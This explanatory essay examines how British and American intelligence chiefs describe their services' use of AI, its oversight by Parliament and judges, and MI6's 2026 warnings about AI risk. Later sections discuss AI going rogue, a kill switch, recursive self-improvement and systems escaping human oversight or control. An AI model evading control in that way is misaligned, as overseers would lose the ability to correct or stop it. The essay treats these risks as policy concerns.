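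Moore's remarks about Beijing reflect this tension, though he didn't discuss it. He accused the Chinese authorities of "preventing inconvenient truths from being revealed", then shortly afterwards noted that China's draft AI regulations stressed "veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity" and said he agreed. His successor was still calling for a global agreement in December 2026, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026).

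### Human agency after Prague

In Prague Moore punned that "my agency is dedicated to preserving human agency". Metreweli took the second meaning, people's power to make their own choices, as the theme of her first speech as Chief in December 2025. She had studied anthropology, then psychology and AI, and had run agents in hostile territory before she took charge of MI6's technology. She repeated that AI would "augment, not replace" human skills, but she asked more of her officers than Moore had, wanting them to be as comfortable with code as with human sources and as fluent in Python as in foreign languages.

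She also described thanking a foreign agent who had taken extraordinary risks for MI6 over several decades. When she asked why, the agent answered, "Your values. Your integrity and respect." This is one anecdote, chosen by a service that wants more agents, but it fits the argument that people trust an institution as well as an officer.

Moore had mostly predicted what machines would be unable to do, while Metreweli was more concerned with what people should keep doing themselves. She said that "only people can decide which path to follow". This is more convincing as a rule about responsibility than as a statement of fact, since software already makes plenty of decisions. Better machines don't make such a rule obsolete. If an AI system recommends approaching an official and his government then executes him, someone at MI6 should have to answer for it. SCSP wants a similar rule in the United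 States, with an accountable person making the final decision to recruit.

The rule may be hard to keep in practice. A former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, who had worked with Metreweli and admired her speech, wrote in The Cipher Brief's *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World* that as the CIA's tools became more powerful, "the temptation to treat output as authority grew stronger". An officer who approves every recommendation the software makes is not really making the decisions.

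Moore returned to the value of agents on 4 February 2026 at Vanderbilt University, where he spoke with Paul Nakasone, a retired American general. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Institute of National Security and Dialogue Vanderbilt host former MI6 chief* (2026) quotes him praising intercepted communications as "unparalleled, brilliant, real-time intelligence". He said a source close to a senior general could add the discussion behind what the interceptors heard. This case is more modest than the one he made in Prague and easier to defend, because the agent only has to add something that machines do not collect.

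He also said that trust in MI6 depended on agents' confidence that it would protect their identities, according to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Richard Moore on Alliances, Intelligence, and a World Between Peace and War* (2026). But he called surveillance in China "astonishing", with systems that recognise people by their walk or their irises, and repeated his 2021 statement that China had exported much of this technology. A source close to a senior general in a country that uses it would be among the most valuable to MI6 but also among the hardest to meet safely.

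## The 2024 article and interview with CIA Director William Burns

On 7 September 2024 the *Financial Times* published an article by Moore and Burns, and they appeared on stage at the newspaper's weekend festival in London. The heads of MI6 and the CIA had never before written an article together or appeared together in public, though Burns said they had held the same kind of conversation in front of their own staff. The CIA (2024) called the event a "foreign policy keynote discussion". Roula Khalaf, the newspaper's editor, interviewed them mostly about Ukraine, the Middle East and China, and reached AI with only a few minutes left.

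The article has two sentences on how the services used AI. Burns and Moore wrote that they were using AI, including generative AI, to summarise, come up with ideas and find key information "in a sea of data". They were also training AI to help protect their own operations and to "red team" them, which means testing a plan by playing the adversary. They wrote "we" throughout, so a reader can't tell which service was doing what.

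### Four uses of AI

An officer with 300 pages of reports to read before a meeting can use a language model to summarise them in two. The model may invent something, but software can make this easier to catch by linking each sentence of the summary to its source page. The links don't show what the model left out. Suppose an agent reports that a minister will resign, and says he heard this from the minister's driver. If the summary includes the resignation but not the driver, it contains nothing false, but the officer can't tell from it that the claim is hearsay.

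Mistakes matter least when the officer only wants ideas. She might ask for twenty ways to start a conversation with a shipping official at a trade fair and use only one. However, a counter-intelligence officer who asks a similar model the same question may get much the same list, so the first officer's opponents could already be watching for a suggestion she thinks is clever.

Software that searches millions of messages for the few that matter will flag some innocent ones and miss some important ones. Officers discover the false matches when they read them, but they have to test for the misses. They could hide 50 messages they know are important among the rest and count how many the software finds. If it finds 45, it probably misses about one in ten messages of that kind. It may do far worse with a kind nobody thought to hide, such as messages in a terrorist group's new code.

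Red teaming is the most relevant of the four to the surveillance problem Moore described in 2021. The article doesn't explain how it works, but one plausible method is to give the software an officer's planned route, hotel bookings and phone records, and have it look for him as a hostile service would. It might find that he switches off his phone on the same evenings as a certain local official. He can then change his habits before anyone else spots the pattern.

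Such a warning is useful even if the software is often wrong, because a false alarm usually wastes only the time it takes to change a plan. A clean result is much less useful, since the hostile service may have records that MI6 doesn't know about. The software would also need details of many secret operations, which would make it very valuable to steal. Burns and Moore said they "are training" this AI but "are now using" the other kinds, so it may not have been ready in 2024.

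There is recent evidence that AI can find weaknesses in computer systems. In December 2026 Metreweli said that defenders were racing to patch vulnerabilities AI had discovered (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026). But a programmer can confirm a software flaw by attacking a copy of the program. MI6 has no copy of a hostile service's cameras and records, so it can't confirm the safety of a travel plan this way. Burns and Moore gave no test results for any of the four uses.

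### Moore's counter-terrorism example

On stage, Moore gave one example of how large language models help MI6, which looks for people in terrorist groups whom it could "approach or disrupt". According to the CIA's transcript, he said the models were "brilliant at wading through" the internet's "ocean of extremist bilge" and distilling it. He said they gave officers "the sort of vernacular" to use when framing an approach.

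In practice, software might first collect thousands of posts from places where the group's supporters talk. The model would summarise them and explain the slang, such as nicknames for preachers and insults for rival factions. An officer would then choose a person, decide who to pretend to be and write the first message using the model's notes. She would judge whether his reply sounded curious or suspicious, and later decide whether to meet him and how to keep him safe. Moore credited the model only with reading and distilling the material and helping with the vernacular.

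He introduced the example by talking about identifying targets, but he didn't say that the model chose them. MI6 usually loses only a conversation over a mistake about slang, but a mistake about who belongs to the group could lead it to "disrupt" a man who had done nothing except post angry messages.

Slang also dates quickly. If the model relied on last year's posts, it might suggest a phrase that the group had dropped after a split, and an officer who used it would sound like a policeman. Even accurate slang can be wrong for the officer's cover. Someone posing as a sympathetic businessman who has never met the group should sound like an outsider, so the officer has to decide how much slang to leave out.

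Moore picked an easy case, because the posts are public, there are far too many for people to read, and an officer who knows the group can often spot a bad summary. Success with such material is weak evidence that a model would do well with a single agent's secret reports, which very few people are allowed to see and check.

### Burns on analysts

The CIA's analysts weigh information from many sources and write assessments for the government. Burns said AI would help them digest "massive amounts" of open and secret material but was "not going to replace our best human analysts". He said it would let them concentrate on the "so what question" of why the president should care about something and what the options are.

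That is a sensible division of labour, but the two jobs overlap. A model that cuts 500 reports to five pages has already selected what seems to matter. If it leaves out a fuel shortage at a remote airbase, the analyst won't ask what the shortage means. Burns's promise also covered only the best analysts, many of whom presumably learned their judgement by spending years with the raw material that AI will now read for them. The CIA may need another way to train their successors.

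### What Khalaf didn't find out

Khalaf began her questions about AI by saying that, as she understood it, MI6 used it to game out operations and predict how people would behave. She asked whether MI6 was developing its own models or using ChatGPT. Moore replied that "you'd worry if you were just using ChatGPT", because everyone in the world would then be able to see it. He then talked about how much AI was changing society and gave his terrorism example.

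He was exaggerating, since other users can't normally read what someone types into ChatGPT. But the company that runs it may be able to, and no intelligence service wants an outside company to hold a list of the people it is curious about. His answer rules out relying on the public service, but a company could install the model behind it on computers that MI6 controls. MI6 could also adapt a model that anyone can download, or build its own. The article's phrase "training AI" doesn't show whether MI6 is building its own model, because engineers can also train somebody else's model further.

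The choice affects both secrecy and reliability. If MI6 buys a model, it relies partly on the company's account of how the model was made. If it adapts one that anyone can download, its opponents can study the original for weaknesses.

Moore was clearer about why MI6 needed AI, saying that unless it kept on top of the technology, "we would very quickly lose relevance". That sounds less confident than his argument in Prague, but both can be true, as can Younger's two predictions.

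Khalaf then asked Burns whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can, should have a "kill switch" in case it went rogue. "Yeah. I mean I think there are huge challenges," he said, and turned to the CIA's partnerships with companies and the need to "get ahead of competitors like China". His "Yeah" may have been agreement or just a way to start the sentence. Khalaf had no time to follow up, and ended by asking both men about their favourite spy gadgets.

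Competition with China makes a kill switch harder to rely on, because a government that thinks it is six months ahead of its rival has a strong reason to leave the system running. The switch also has to reach every copy, and no government can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. According to Constantin, Metreweli said two years later that "released models cannot be recalled."

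### Sharing AI with the CIA and France

Moore told Khalaf that MI6 and the CIA developed operational technology together, as well as sharing intelligence and running joint operations. Under a "best athlete model", the service better placed for an operation took it on. By Khalaf's count, the CIA has seven times as many staff as MI6, so MI6 probably gains access to tools it couldn't afford alone.

But if both services tested their plans with the same red-teaming software, a camera network missing from its data could expose officers from both. Separate tools would cost more, but one might reveal a risk that the other missed.

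In Paris that November, Moore said that MI6 and France's DGSE "have shared our AI strategies" to understand the technology's potential and the threat it posed to free societies. He also said that their engineers and data scientists talked regularly and that they learned from each other about technology for operations, so the co-operation probably goes beyond sharing documents. Moore had told Khalaf, though, that MI6 and the CIA shared more with each other than with anyone else.

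### Who can check

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can ask about these uses in secret. It has nine members from both Houses, and its remit covers MI6's policies, spending, administration and operations (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). In the committee's *Press Notice* (2025), the chairman, Lord Beamish, calls it the only body that can scrutinise the agencies on Parliament's behalf. The previous committee stopped sitting in May 2024, four months before the article appeared, so any questions about the article were left to its successor.

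The Intelligence and Security Committee has since examined cloud technologies, which let people store data and run programs on large banks of shared computers. Burns and Moore said in the article that they used these technologies so that their data scientists could make the most of their data. Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, told Parliament as prime minister that he had received the committee's report on cloud technologies on 5 January and that the government had replied on 6 March. His short statement did not mention AI. Both documents are closed to the public, so outsiders can't know what the committee found, though it may well have asked who owns the computers and who can see what is on them.

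The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the agencies' use of intrusive powers, such as intercepting messages and holding bulk data. The commissioner's inspectors can ask why an officer searched for someone and whether the search was authorised. This should help if a model keeps pointing officers towards innocent people. It helps less if a model writes an inaccurate summary, because an officer can follow every rule and still believe something false. Inspectors would have to compare the summary with the original reports to find the error. Neither the commissioner nor the committee oversees the CIA, so they could examine only MI6's side of a tool the two services built together.

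### Metreweli's warning in Doha

Burns and Moore had presented AI mainly as something their services had to master. Metreweli spent much more time on its dangers at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar, on 5 December 2026. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) said technological change was "accelerating the pace and scale of every threat". *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that MI6 and its partners were tracking "potentially catastrophic risks". AI might make it easier to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography society depends on.

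She also raised the danger that Khalaf had put to Burns. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) quotes her as calling "recursive self-improvement" imminent. The phrase means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. She wanted mechanisms to stop their capabilities from surging "beyond our ability to oversee or control them".

She proposed that developers everywhere, including in China, let independent testers examine their models before release. That makes sense if nobody can recall a model afterwards. But a test just before release would come too late if a model went wrong inside the company while helping to build its successor. According to ABC News, she also urged developers to open their laboratories to testing, which could catch the problem earlier if testers had access during that work.

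Testing on that scale would need far more money. Constantin reports that Metreweli said the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, received 0.004% of global AI spending.

Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) notes that Metreweli also wanted Britain and China to set up crisis hotlines and report AI incidents to each other, but she announced no agreement or timetable. A hotline helps only if the caller knows that something has gone wrong and is willing to admit it to the other country, which may be spying on the laboratory where it happened.

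Intelligence services already have some practice talking to rivals. Moore told Khalaf that he and Burns both talked to their Chinese counterparts. Burns, who had been to China twice in the previous year, said such channels helped to avoid "unnecessary misunderstandings and inadvertent collisions". In Doha, Metreweli praised the "quiet channels" through which MI6 engages its adversaries. She said those adversaries were often just as worried about how the world was changing. Intelligence services could use these channels to send the first messages about a hotline, though governments would still have to agree on what each side must report.

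Metreweli and Moore differ partly because they spoke at different times. Moore had already hoped for global coordination in 2023, and Metreweli still called MI6 an early adopter of AI. By the time she spoke, however, MI5 had opened a centre to study AI threats, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's benefits system. Burnham has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency, which rotates among a group of large economies, in 2027, according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026).

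Burns's successor at the CIA, John Ratcliffe, responded to Metreweli the same day at a defence forum in California. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reports that he talked about AI's promise for disease research and for food and water security, and said people should make sure it was "properly directed for the right things". His remarks concerned AI in general and added nothing to what Burns had disclosed about the CIA's own tools. They also did not address Metreweli's main worry, because a company could direct an AI system towards curing a disease and still lose control of it.
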